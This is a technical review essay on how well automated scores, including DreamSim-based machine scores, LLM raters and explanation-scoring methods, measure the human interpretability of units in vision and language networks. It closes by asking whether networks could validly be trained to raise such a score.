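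Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that the task closely mirrors how researchers practise mechanistic interpretability, although they acknowledge that another experimental design might change the results. The resemblance is partial because publications, as Borowski and colleagues note, often show a single strongly activating image for a unit, sometimes several, and only occasionally images that activate it weakly. A researcher who names what a few top images have in common is doing something closer to the semanticity task, but without any check on the answer.

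A better argument for the forced-choice task is that the unit determines the right answer. One photograph activates the unit more than the other, so no heatmap method or language model has to judge what the participant did. The task also gives reliable scores for single units. IMI has 30 answers per unit, while Colin and colleagues spread theirs over many directions, with an average of one to three clicks for each. Those are enough to compare models but too few to calibrate a score for single units.

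Elimination also explains only part of people's accuracy. People score 83% for ResNet-50, which is 33 points above chance, and elimination alone accounts for 10 of those points. For ViT-B/32, they score 30 points above chance, and elimination alone accounts for 3.6. Most correct answers that are not guesses must therefore involve the positive images.

Two small changes would remove most of the shortcut and keep these advantages. Experimenters could leave out the negative explanation images and use a randomly chosen photograph as the wrong query, instead of one from the bottom of the ranking. Participants would then have no pattern to rule out. The task would be harder, and experimenters would have to collect new human scores, but they could adapt the machine score by dropping its elimination part.

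The formula could also help measure how much the shortcut matters for individual units. Researchers could pick units in IMI with a large elimination part and a small recognition part, and others with the same human scores on the forced-choice task but the opposite pattern. They could then ask people to describe both kinds from the positive images alone. If the objection is right, people should describe the first kind vaguely and disagree with one another about it.

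## What rating millions of units has found, and how far to trust it

Zimmermann and colleagues used the machine score to rate more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Almost all the models come from timm, a public library of trained vision networks, and all were trained at least partly on ImageNet. The researchers skipped each network's first and last layers.

A survey of this size averages over tens of thousands of units, so it has almost no sampling error. By comparison, IMI has about 84 units per network, and if human scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 84 units has a standard error of 0.016. Averaging over so many units also cancels the machine score's random errors on single units, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects a whole kind of network or layer. Many of the survey's findings rest on differences of a few hundredths, which a small bias could produce.

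### Differences between networks

The networks' average machine scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91. Scores change little across most of the ranking, and the larger differences are at its two ends. GoogLeNet ranks first with an average of 0.908, and it also ranked first among the nine networks that people rated. Among the networks more accurate than GoogLeNet, the highest scorer is a version of ResNet-34, which trails it by only 0.004. That gap is too small to mean much, so it is safer to say that GoogLeNet is among the most interpretable networks by this measure.

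Gaps between architectures also need careful interpretation. The elimination baselines that Colin and colleagues measured with people differ by 6.4 percentage points between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. That is more than half of the 11-point gap between the highest and lowest of the 835 networks.

### The tail of low-scoring units

Networks differ in average score mostly because of their worst units. The unit at the 95th percentile scores around 0.95 in most networks, but the score at the 5th percentile ranges from a little above 0.5 to nearly 0.8, depending on the network.

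Zimmermann and colleagues examined the distribution of scores in 15 networks. In networks with a small or medium spread, the scores have one peak and a long lower tail. In the five networks with the largest spread, the scores have two peaks, one where other networks have theirs and another just above 0.5, where the simulated rater is hardly better than guessing. If units in the upper peak average 0.91 and units in the lower peak average 0.55, a network needs about 30% of its units in the lower peak for its average to fall to 0.80.

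People confirmed that the lowest-scoring units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 are hard to understand, but the researchers did not run that test on the networks whose scores form two humps. The four with the largest spread are ResMLP-12, ResMLP-24, ResMLP-36 and GMixer-24. These networks alternate between layers that combine features at one place in the image and layers that combine information across places, and are neither convolutional networks nor transformers. The researchers show one low-scoring unit from each, and judging by the layer names, three of the four come from layers that combine information across places.

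Each output of such a layer corresponds to a place in the image, or to a mixture of places, rather than to a feature. The researchers do not explain how they treated these layers. If they kept these outputs as units and averaged over the features, each unit would measure something like the overall activity in one part of the image, and nobody would expect it to represent a concept. In that case, the low scores are correct but result from an odd choice of unit, and they reveal little about how hard the network is to interpret.

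Units that barely respond could also contribute to the lower hump. The cutoff for excluding constant units is so low that a unit whose activation varies by a millionth is still included, though the photographs that activate it most and least may be nearly arbitrary. Plotting each unit's score against its activation range would show how many low scores arise this way. Colin and colleagues link the tail to superposition, which is also plausible, but the survey did not test it.

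### Accuracy

Zimmermann and colleagues most strongly emphasize their finding that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy have lower machine scores. They give the correlation as −0.5 (Pearson) and −0.55 (Spearman) in the text, but as −0.54 and −0.59 in the plot. The mismatch makes little difference, since accuracy accounts for between a quarter and a third of the differences between networks by either pair of numbers. They found no trend with the size of a network's input images.

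The trade-off is mild for networks that do well on both counts. The researchers list those that no other network beats on accuracy and machine score at once, including these:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average machine score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 (one of several training recipes) | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
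| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Going from GoogLeNet to this version of ResNet-50 gains 12 points of accuracy and costs 0.007 of machine score. (Two other entries in the list must be misprints. It gives a pruned ResNet-101 variant a score of 0.985, which would beat GoogLeNet on both counts and remove it from the list, and it gives the network BEiT v2 a score of 0.39, well below guessing.)

The 835 networks are not all independent. They include 18 versions of the plain ResNet-50 from timm alone, which differ only in their training. But even if the collection were equivalent to only 100 independent networks, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.07, so chance could not explain it. Comparing accuracy with machine score among those 18 versions would be a useful test, because any relation between the two could not come from the architecture, but the researchers do not report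 that comparison.

Errors in the machine score could produce the correlation, because a small bias would be enough. If the networks' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is a guess from their range, a network one standard deviation more accurate than another scores only about 0.01 lower. Elimination could account for some of that difference. It helped people more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, and if this holds for other convolutional networks and transformers, it lowers the scores of transformers, which are common among the most accurate networks. More accurate networks may also have more units that respond to an abstract idea, and DreamSim probably underrates such units.

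The choice of photographs is another possible cause. All explanation images come from the ImageNet training set, but many accurate networks learned from larger collections first. Five of the six networks above 85% in the list of best trade-offs have names that indicate earlier training on a version of ImageNet with over 21,000 classes. Some of their units may respond to things that are rare in the standard set's 1,000 classes, so their top photographs from that set would not show well what they respond to. This would affect human scores too, since people saw the same photographs. The evidence is mixed. Of the two networks in IMI that learned from captioned images, CLIP ResNet-50 has the second-highest machine score of the nine, after GoogLeNet, and CLIP ViT-B/32 has the lowest.

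### What human raters add

In their human study of nine networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no relation between accuracy and interpretability with photographs. With synthetic images, interpretability may have declined as accuracy rose. Nine networks are too few to contradict the survey, because if the true correlation were −0.5, a study of that size would give a statistically significant result only about one time in four.

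Colin and colleagues go further and call interpretability "orthogonal to task performance". They computed rank correlations across their six vision transformers for three kinds of performance:

| Performance on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Labelling each region of a scene | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

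None of these correlations is statistically significant, so Colin and colleagues conclude that performance and interpretability are unrelated. But the three correlations with ImageNet accuracy are almost the same size as those in the survey of 835 networks. With only six networks, a correlation of −0.48 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.5. Colin and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power, but their data don't justify calling performance and interpretability "orthogonal".

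Their results are, if anything, weak support for the survey. Their tasks have no wrong option to eliminate and do not use DreamSim, so those two sources of error cannot explain why the sign and size match the survey's. But six networks are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of their other differences. The two networks trained only on labelled images are more interpretable and less accurate than the other four, so the kind of training might explain both differences.

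### A measure that gives the opposite answer

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* that more accurate networks are more interpretable. Their measure uses the vector that a network computes for an image just before classifying it. They collect concepts, either from patches of photographs or from phrases that the language model GPT-3 produced for each class, and find a direction in the network's vector space for each concept. The dot product of the image's vector with a direction measures how strongly the image expresses that concept.

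They then set all but the largest of these values to zero and train a simple classifier on the rest. They divide its accuracy by that of a classifier that uses the full vector to get the share of accuracy retained. They repeat this while keeping more or fewer concepts, and the area under the resulting curve is the network's score. Swin-T, a small transformer, classifies 81.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly from its full vectors and 78.7% through concepts, so it retains 96.6% of its accuracy. The larger and more accurate ViT-L retains 98.7%.

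Shen and colleagues computed this score for 14 networks from four families, using four kinds of concept library and four datasets. The score rose with accuracy in all cases, most clearly among networks of the same family but different sizes.

This does not contradict the survey, because the measure does not evaluate individual units. If someone rotated a network's vector space so that every new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, the concept directions would rotate too, so every dot product and the score of Shen and colleagues would stay the same. But the photographs that activate each unit most could change completely, and so could the machine score. A network can therefore become easier to describe through concepts while its units become harder to understand.

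The measure also depends on the network's accuracy. A network that separates the classes well should keep most of its accuracy under many kinds of compression, whether or not people can understand the concepts. Replacing the concepts with random directions would show how much of the score comes from this effect. The calculation involves no human judgement of the concepts, and one of the four libraries treats each image patch as a concept.

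### One network during training

To see how the machine score relates to accuracy within a single network, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and computed the score after each. The untrained network, whose units respond largely to colour, seems to have scored at least about 0.75, where the axis of their plot starts. After one epoch the score was about 0.93, higher than that of any finished network in the survey, and almost all the gain came from the later layers. The score then fell over the rest of training while accuracy kept rising.

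The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and plain shapes, because these already help a little; blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. They think it later replaces these with detectors for more complex things that people find harder to recognise. They show photographs for a few units after the first epoch and at the end of training, and the early ones have more obvious themes. However, they picked the units whose scores fell the most, so the pictures illustrate the drop but don't show what generally caused it.

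The machine score may exaggerate the drop. A colour or texture that fills the picture affects DreamSim's vector for the whole image, while a detail in one corner hardly does. If units shift from responding to colours to responding to details during training, their machine scores would fall even if people could still find the details. Elimination could add to this effect, since it is easier when the negative images are alike. A unit that responds to blue may have negative images that are all orange, while a unit that responds to something more complex probably has more varied ones.

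Asking human raters would settle the question for less than 2,800 dollars. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel needed 86 units to detect a difference of ten points. Detecting a difference of five points takes four times as many, so about 350 units from the first epoch and 350 from the last, at under four dollars each.

Shen and colleagues also tracked their score while training a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B. The score is high at the start, because the classifier that uses concepts and the one that uses the full vector are equally bad, and later it rises gradually with accuracy. They consider the high early values irrelevant to finished networks, but these values show that the score can be high when there is little to interpret. Something similar is true of the machine score.

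### Networks that no longer work

The clearest example comes from pruning, which means removing some of a network's weights to make it smaller. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet by removing single weights, whole filters, or the connections from selected input channels. Without retraining, heavy pruning reduced accuracy to around 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Retraining for 50 epochs restored most of the lost accuracy. A network that had lost 80% of its parameters through cut connections reached 70.5%, slightly more than the original.

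The average machine score did not follow any of this. Its correlation with the share of weights removed was 0.092, and the networks that guessed at random still had high scores. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network might do little more than distinguish colours, so that it would classify almost at random even though a person could easily predict which images activate its units.

That seems right, and it need not involve any error by DreamSim. The score rates each unit separately, but accuracy depends on how later layers combine the units. Pruning can ruin that combination while many units still respond to much the same things as before. So a high average shows at most that the units are easy to tell apart by their extreme images, not that the network does anything useful with them. Someone could understand every unit of a network that can no longer classify photographs.

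They also found low scores in every version of GoogLeNet for the units in its last layer, softmax, which has one unit for each class. This is harder to explain, because these units should be among the clearest. The top images for the "beagle" unit should be beagles, and DreamSim recognises categories well. Zimmermann and colleagues left last layers out of their survey, so their data cannot be used to check this result.

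One possible cause is that there were too few photographs. Twenty trials require 200 strongly activating photographs per unit. The ImageNet training set has enough, with about 1,300 per class, but a smaller set may not. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class, so the positive queries for a "beagle" unit, which are the photographs ranked 181 to 200, would all show something else. Von Rad and Seuffert say that they used the network's training data, but not whether they used all of it.

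They also found that a network's accuracy on a class does not predict the score of that class's unit, with correlations below 0.09 in three pruned networks, and they count this against the score. This is much weaker evidence than the low scores, because 200 of a class's 1,300 images at the top of its unit's ranking are enough to fill every trial. That can happen even for a class the network often gets wrong.

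### Depth, width and layer type

Zimmermann and colleagues also report that deeper layers and wider layers (those with more units) score higher for interpretability. They give strong correlations in the main text, but computed them after sorting the layers into bins by depth or width and averaging the scores within each bin. An appendix gives the correlations for individual layers.

| Kind of layer | Property | Correlation of bin averages | Correlation of single layers |
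|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | Depth | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Batch normalisation | Depth | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Layer normalisation | Depth | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Group normalisation | Depth | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Convolutional and linear | Width | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Batch normalisation | Width | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Averaging removes the scatter of single layers around the trend, and that scatter is what makes a correlation low. If the trend is a straight line and each bin holds m layers, a correlation of r between single layers becomes roughly

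r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/m)

between bin averages. With 100 layers in each bin, 0.26 becomes 0.94. With 1,000, even 0.06 becomes 0.89. The value for bins therefore mostly reflects how many layers the researchers had. For single layers, depth accounts for about 14% of the variance in convolutional and linear layers, and width for about 7%.

The width trend is also based on only five bins. The rank correlation of their averages is 0.70 for convolutional and linear layers, and five points in random order would give a correlation at least that far from zero about 23% of the time.

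The depth trend is more convincing, because the plotted curve has the same shape for several kinds of layer. The score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. A straight-line correlation fits this curve poorly, so the 14% figure may somewhat understate how much depth matters. DreamSim gives more weight to foreground objects, which could produce part of the rise, since units in later layers respond to kinds of objects more often. One could test this by checking whether the human scores in IMI follow the same curve.

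Zimmermann and colleagues take the width trend as a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more, would make a network more interpretable. They expected this from the idea of superposition, since a wider layer has more room to give each feature its own unit. But they note that other properties, such as depth, may vary with width. In many convolutional networks later layers are wider, so the width trend may repeat the depth trend.

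A more direct test is to compare networks that differ mainly in width. WideResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with wider layers, ranks just below ResNet-50 on the standard machine score and just above it on the harder version. This gives little reason to expect widening to improve interpretability much, although two networks are too few to be sure.

Linear layers score highest, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences are small but statistically significant. Normalisation itself cannot cause the gap between convolution and batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, which preserves the order of the photographs or, if the multiplier is negative, reverses it. Reversing the order swaps the positive and negative images, which does not change the machine score. So a convolutional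 channel and the normalised channel right after it should have the same score.

The difference must come from something else, such as networks that normalise before the convolution, or software that counts the activation function as part of the normalisation layer. In the ResNet-50 the researchers trained, where normalisation directly follows each convolution, they saw no general difference between the two.

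### Directions from sparse autoencoders

The survey rated neurons and channels. In a separate experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50 and rated the resulting directions.

The GoogLeNet layer already had an average score of 0.912, and the directions scored between about 0.90 and 0.92. A newer design, the gated sparse autoencoder, preserved more of GoogLeNet's classification performance for the same number of active directions, but its directions were no easier to understand by this measure. In the ResNet-50 layer, the directions scored higher than the channels, which averaged 0.854. The directions scored 0.892 with an average of 233 active at a time and 0.916 with 99. The highest score was 0.922 with 41 active, in an autoencoder with ten times as many directions as the layer has units.

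A gain of 0.068 is large compared with the range of 0.11 across all 835 networks, but much of it could come from the way the machine score averages similarities. In the earlier example, a unit that responds to both cats and cars scored 0.83 and a unit that responds only to cats scored 0.96, even though people might do equally well on both. If half of the channels in the ResNet-50 layer were like the mixed unit and the autoencoder split them into separate directions, the average would rise by 0.065 without any improvement in human accuracy. The gain would still be useful to a researcher who wants units with one meaning, but it would not be evidence that people predict the directions better than the channels.

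Elimination probably helps less with rarely active directions, so it may distort the comparison the other way. Having people rate the same channels and directions would show how these effects balance out.

The directions also depend partly on chance. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their six networks, changing only the random starting point. Between 50% and 84% of the original directions had a close match in the new set, depending on the network. Leaving out the directions without a match changed a network's localizability by at most 0.033, so the average is fairly stable even though many individual directions are not. Anyone who finds a single direction clear should therefore check that it turns up again in a second autoencoder before treating it as part of the network.

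## Automated raters that use another task or a language model

Zimmermann and colleagues' score imitates people doing the forced-choice task. Other automated scores replace other human judgements, such as whether a unit's top images look alike or whether a written description fits the unit. So agreement with people means something different for each score, and the evidence for it varies a lot.

### Whether the top images look alike

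The simplest alternative leaves out the query images. Klindt and colleagues proposed an *interpretability index*, which takes the five photographs that activate a unit most and averages the similarity of all ten pairs:

II = [sim(x₁, x₂) + sim(x₁, x₃) + … + sim(x₄, x₅)] / 10

They mostly measured similarity with LPIPS. Their printed formula also counts each photograph's similarity to itself and divides by 5, which changes the scale of the index but not the ranking of the units. The index has no natural scale or chance level, so it can only compare units with each other.

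The index avoids the ceiling of the researchers' simulated task and needs ten comparisons per unit, while the task needs 18 per trial. The small number of comparisons made large searches possible. In one ResNet-50 layer, the researchers summed the activations of every pair of neurons (32,640 pairs if the layer has 256 neurons) and computed the index of each sum. Most sums scored lower than the better of their two neurons, but a good fraction scored higher. The index needs only images and responses, so the researchers also applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.

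The index corresponds to one of the four similarities in the machine score's margin. If the strongly activating query is the same sort of image as the positive explanation images, it is about as similar to them as they are to one another. The other three similarities involve the wrong query or the negative images and have no counterpart in the index, so elimination cannot raise it. But the index doesn't test whether anyone could predict the response to a new image, and with only five photographs, chance can affect it. If a unit responds equally to cats and cars, its top five will all show the same thing about one time in sixteen, and the index will then rate it as highly as a unit that responds only to cats.

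Klindt and colleagues' main comparison with people, which gives an AUC of up to 0.71, tests the simulated task rather than the index. It supports using LPIPS in place of human judgement in early layers, but it doesn't show that units with a higher index have higher human scores. Researchers could use IMI to check whether they do.

### The monosemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on the same idea but counts all images instead of a fixed number of top ones. Its *monosemanticity score* starts with an image encoder, usually DINOv2, which turns each photograph into a vector. The similarity s(n, m) is the cosine between the vectors of photographs n and m. The researchers then rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If a(n) is the rescaled activation for photograph n, each pair gets the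 weight a(n) × a(m), and the score is the weighted average

MS = Σ a(n) a(m) s(n, m) / Σ a(n) a(m),

where both sums run over all pairs of different photographs.

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which cannot be what the researchers computed. Suppose a unit responds fully to 50 koala photographs in a set of 50,000 images and not at all to the rest, and the koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The published formula gives this unit a score below one millionth, yet the researchers report 0.9 for a unit that responds to close-ups of koalas. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.9, and the paper's text also describes a weighted average.

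This score works well for units that rarely respond, but it hardly distinguishes between a model's original neurons. In all five CLIP layers tested, the best and the worst original neuron both score 0.01. This is probably because an original neuron responds to some degree to almost every photograph, so nearly all pairs have some weight and the score is close to the average similarity of two random photographs. If the activations follow a bell curve centred halfway between the lowest and the highest, the 50 strongest of 50,000 photographs supply only a few millionths of the total weight, so the score would barely change even if all 50 showed koalas.

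The researchers found much higher scores for directions from sparse autoencoders, with averages from 0.03 to 0.23 depending on the layer and the design. Some of that gain must come from sparsity itself. People may still be able to understand the original neurons, since participants in the IMI study chose correctly about 80% of the time even for neurons of models trained on captioned images. But a score that counts the whole range of activations partly addresses the complaint that the forced-choice task tests only the extremes.

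To check the score against people, the researchers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two grids, each with the 16 photographs that activate one unit most. The question was "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered for each of 1,000 pairs of units, and the majority decided. In total, 71 people took part. The majority chose the unit with the higher score more often when the two scores were further apart:

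| Gap between the two scores | Pairs | Majority agrees with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 63 | 100% |

The researchers give 79.0% as the overall agreement, for gaps spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. (The reported figures don't quite match, since the rows of the table average about 82% and the main text gives 93.5% for the widest gap.) In practice, the gaps between units are not spread evenly. In a typical autoencoder from the study, the scores have a mean of about 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores tail off exponentially, most pairs of units are less than 0.2 apart, and the score would agree with people on only about two pairs in three.

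Some of the disagreement comes from people, because they can't be expected to agree about two sets that look equally coherent. The benchmark the researchers planned to release lists only the majority choice for each pair, so we can't tell from it how often another three people would have made the same choice. The study therefore has no equivalent of the noise ceiling for IMI.

People in this study judged whether images look alike, without predicting anything. A unit that responds to wristwatches in very different scenes would probably score lower than one that responds to koalas, even if people could predict both units' responses equally well.

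### Language models as raters

A language model can replace a human rater more directly, because it can follow the same instructions and look at the same examples. Paulo and Belrose tested this for text in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which also appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*. Their units are directions that sparse autoencoders found in SmolLM2, a small language model.

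Each trial of their task, *intruder detection*, shows five short passages of text. Four of them activate the unit and the fifth, the intruder, does not. Some tokens (words or word fragments) are highlighted in each passage. In the four activating passages these are the tokens where the unit responds, and in the intruder they are random. The rater has to pick the intruder, and a unit's score is the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 20%.

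The two authors did the task themselves for 56 units and were right 65% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the same task, and its accuracy for each unit correlated with theirs at 0.84 (95% confidence interval about 0.74 to 0.90). The correlations for four other language models were between 0.64 and 0.83, and the smallest model had the lowest.

The human scores in this study rest on only 10 to 20 answers per unit. At 65% accuracy and 15 answers, the standard error is 0.12. A third of the units scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%, which suggests a standard deviation of around 0.3. The noise ceiling on the correlation is then about 0.9, so the language model comes close to it. However, the raters were experts who had designed the task. In a smaller comparison of 40 units, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one human rater's scores and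 0.69 with the other's, so the result may depend on the rater.

Intruder detection also handles weak activations better than the harder versions of the image task, in which only the queries were weaker. Paulo and Belrose divide a unit's activations into ten equal bands and take all four activating passages from the same band, so the passages show what the unit does at that level. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest band than in the strongest, but stayed well above chance.

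Raters can do little by elimination in this task, because only one passage doesn't activate the unit. But they might find the intruder because its highlighting looks arbitrary, without knowing what the other four passages have in common. A unit often responds to one kind of token or to several neighbouring ones, whereas the highlighting in the intruder is random. Paulo and Belrose match the number of highlighted tokens but not their position or type. Repeating the task without highlighting would show how much this matters, although it would also make some units much harder to recognise.

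They also tried a score that takes less compute and is modelled on the forced-choice task. Like the machine score, it compares each of two queries with a set of activating examples and a set of others, but it uses a small text encoder instead of DreamSim. Its correlation with the human accuracies was only 0.48. The encoder makes one vector for the whole passage, while the unit may respond to a single token. DreamSim has the same weakness with small details in photographs, but this evidently matters much less, because the machine score reaches 0.80 on IMI.

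### Language models that look at images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used two AI systems alongside people to rate images. They took 100 units from a network related to sparse autoencoders, trained on the image model DINOv3, and made images for each unit with three methods. MACO optimises pixels, DiffExplainer searches for a prompt for an image generator, and EnergyDPS, their own method, steers an image generator towards whatever activates the unit. Four people, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite looked at grids of four images without knowing the method. They wrote down what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 to 4:

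| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, and both AI systems stay within the range of the human ratings for every method, but that range is so wide that it would be hard to fall outside it. The raters disagree on whether DiffExplainer or MACO is better. Even the human average is unclear, because the paper's summary puts DiffExplainer slightly ahead (1.95 against 1.92), while the four individual ratings average 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.02 for MACO.

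These are averages over 100 units, so they are a weak test for the same reason as the whole-model averages in IMI. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,800 ratings, enough to compute how well each AI system agrees with people unit by unit, but they report only the averages. The ratings also measure how clear a pattern seems, and a rater who sees a clear pattern may still be unable to predict the unit's response to a new image.

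A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could do the forced-choice task itself. There seems to be no published study of this, or at least none that is easy to find. It would be a natural next step, because researchers could compare the model's answers with the human answers in IMI trial by trial. The model might also correctly judge some units that DreamSim probably misjudges, by spotting the wristwatch or recognizing that a stethoscope and an ambulance are related. But like people, it could answer by elimination, so researchers would have to repeat Colin and colleagues' control on it, with uninformative positive images.

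### Scoring a written explanation

Another approach uses a language model in place of the person who reads a description of a unit and predicts its response. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it for language models in 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of a neuron. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation for each token in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

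Later versions give the language model simpler tasks. In *detection*, it reads the explanation and decides whether a passage activates the unit. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones the unit responds to.

The correct answers come from the unit's activations, as in the forced-choice task, so these scores need no human answers. But they rate the unit and the explanation together. A low score may mean that the unit is obscure or that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose also object to the assumption that an understandable unit must have a meaning one can put into a short sentence. In their data, the scores that use explanations agreed less well with people than intruder detection did:

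| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy at intruder detection |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
| Comparison of text vectors | 0.48 |

The comparison favours the first row because it is the only row where the machine and the people did the same task. None of the people in this study predicted activations from a written explanation, which is the human judgement that fuzzing and detection replace.

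*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar approach to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. A vision-language model describes a large collection of photographs. A "digital twin", a computer model of the animals' visual cortex, then identifies the photographs that most excite and most suppress each neuron. The method condenses the descriptions of these photographs into a hypothesis about what the neuron prefers, and an image generator makes new images from the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the digital twin should respond to these images as predicted. Because the test uses new images, it is stricter than comparing a description with the photographs used to write it. But it involves no human rater, and it tests the hypothesis against a model of the neuron instead of the neuron itself.

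### High scores without reading the explanation

An explanation's score is meaningful only if one needs the explanation to get it. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that, with commonly used test data, one can often get the score without the explanation.

Chen examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 units from the website Neuronpedia. The site's software centers most activating passages on the token with the strongest response and usually marks that token. In passages that don't activate the unit, it marks tokens at other positions. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, ignoring the explanation and the text, therefore has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838.

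Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code, partly by inference. If the marks in the non-activating passages had been placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would not be statistically significant. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so their placement doesn't affect its score of 0.969.

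A short formula gives the most that any such rule can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in how often activating and non-activating passages meet any one condition on their marks. For example, if 97% of activating passages and 1% of the others have a marked middle token, TV is at least 0.96, and the best rule that looks only at the marks scores at least 0.98. If the marks have the same distribution in both kinds of passage, TV is zero and every such rule scores exactly 0.5. One could build test data like this by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one, a method Chen derived but did not try.

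The 2023 simulation data have a different weakness, which is that a predictor can get a higher correlation than GPT-4 by knowing only which texts activate a neuron, and not which tokens in them do. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting a 1 for every token in those texts and a 0 for every token in the others gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, whereas GPT-4's simulator reached 0.160. GPT-4 did not know the order of the texts, so it can't have used this method.

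It is less clear whether these shortcuts have misled anyone. The language models did not seem to rely on the middle token, since they mostly answered correctly when it suggested the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such cases per model. Chen also had a commercial model predict activations for 49 units, both on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut at random positions. The average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the two sets also differed in length and composition. The units' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.73, and Chen found no clear evidence that the shortcut had changed the order. When explanations were swapped between units, the correlation on the randomly cut passages dropped to 0.013, so the model was using the explanations.

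Swapping would also work for the machine score, and it would take little computation because the DreamSim vectors are already stored. Each unit would get the explanation images of another unit from the same layer but keep its own queries. The average score should then be close to 0.5. A clearly higher average would mean that strongly activating images share something across the whole layer, such as a large object in the foreground, and that part of each unit's score is unrelated to that unit.

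## Whether models could validly be trained to raise the score

The machine score was built to measure finished networks, but researchers also hope to use it to make networks that are easier to interpret. In their 2023 study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel hoped for an automated rater that networks could be trained against. A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues opened their paper with the claim that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Their impact statement warns that optimisation could produce networks that "ace our metric" while their inner workings stay obscure, and that someone might then trust such a network because of its score.

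### The argument and its premises

The case for training on the score rests on three premises:

1. In existing networks, people find units with higher machine scores easier to predict.
2. This would still be true in a network trained to raise its machine score.
3. If people can predict a network's units better, they understand the network better.

There is good evidence for the first premise, including a correlation of 0.80 with human scores. The third is doubtful even for existing networks, because people can pass the forced-choice task by elimination. There is no direct evidence for the second. All nine networks in IMI were trained for other goals, so nothing in their training pushed units towards the kinds of image that DreamSim misjudges.

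A unit's machine score reflects both how clear the unit is and DreamSim's errors on it. By the earlier estimates, an existing unit whose machine score is 0.10 higher than another's should have a human score about 0.09 higher on average. Training a model to raise the machine score would change whichever of the two is easier to change. If that is DreamSim's error, a gain of 0.10 could leave the units almost no clearer to people.

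In the closest thing to a test, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring units in GoogLeNet, about one in 170, and found that people did as well on them as predicted. So the score still predicted human performance under fairly strong selection. But selecting among existing units could not create new ones that exploit DreamSim's mistakes.

### Choosing, stopping early and following a gradient

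How much the second premise has to bear depends on how researchers use the score.

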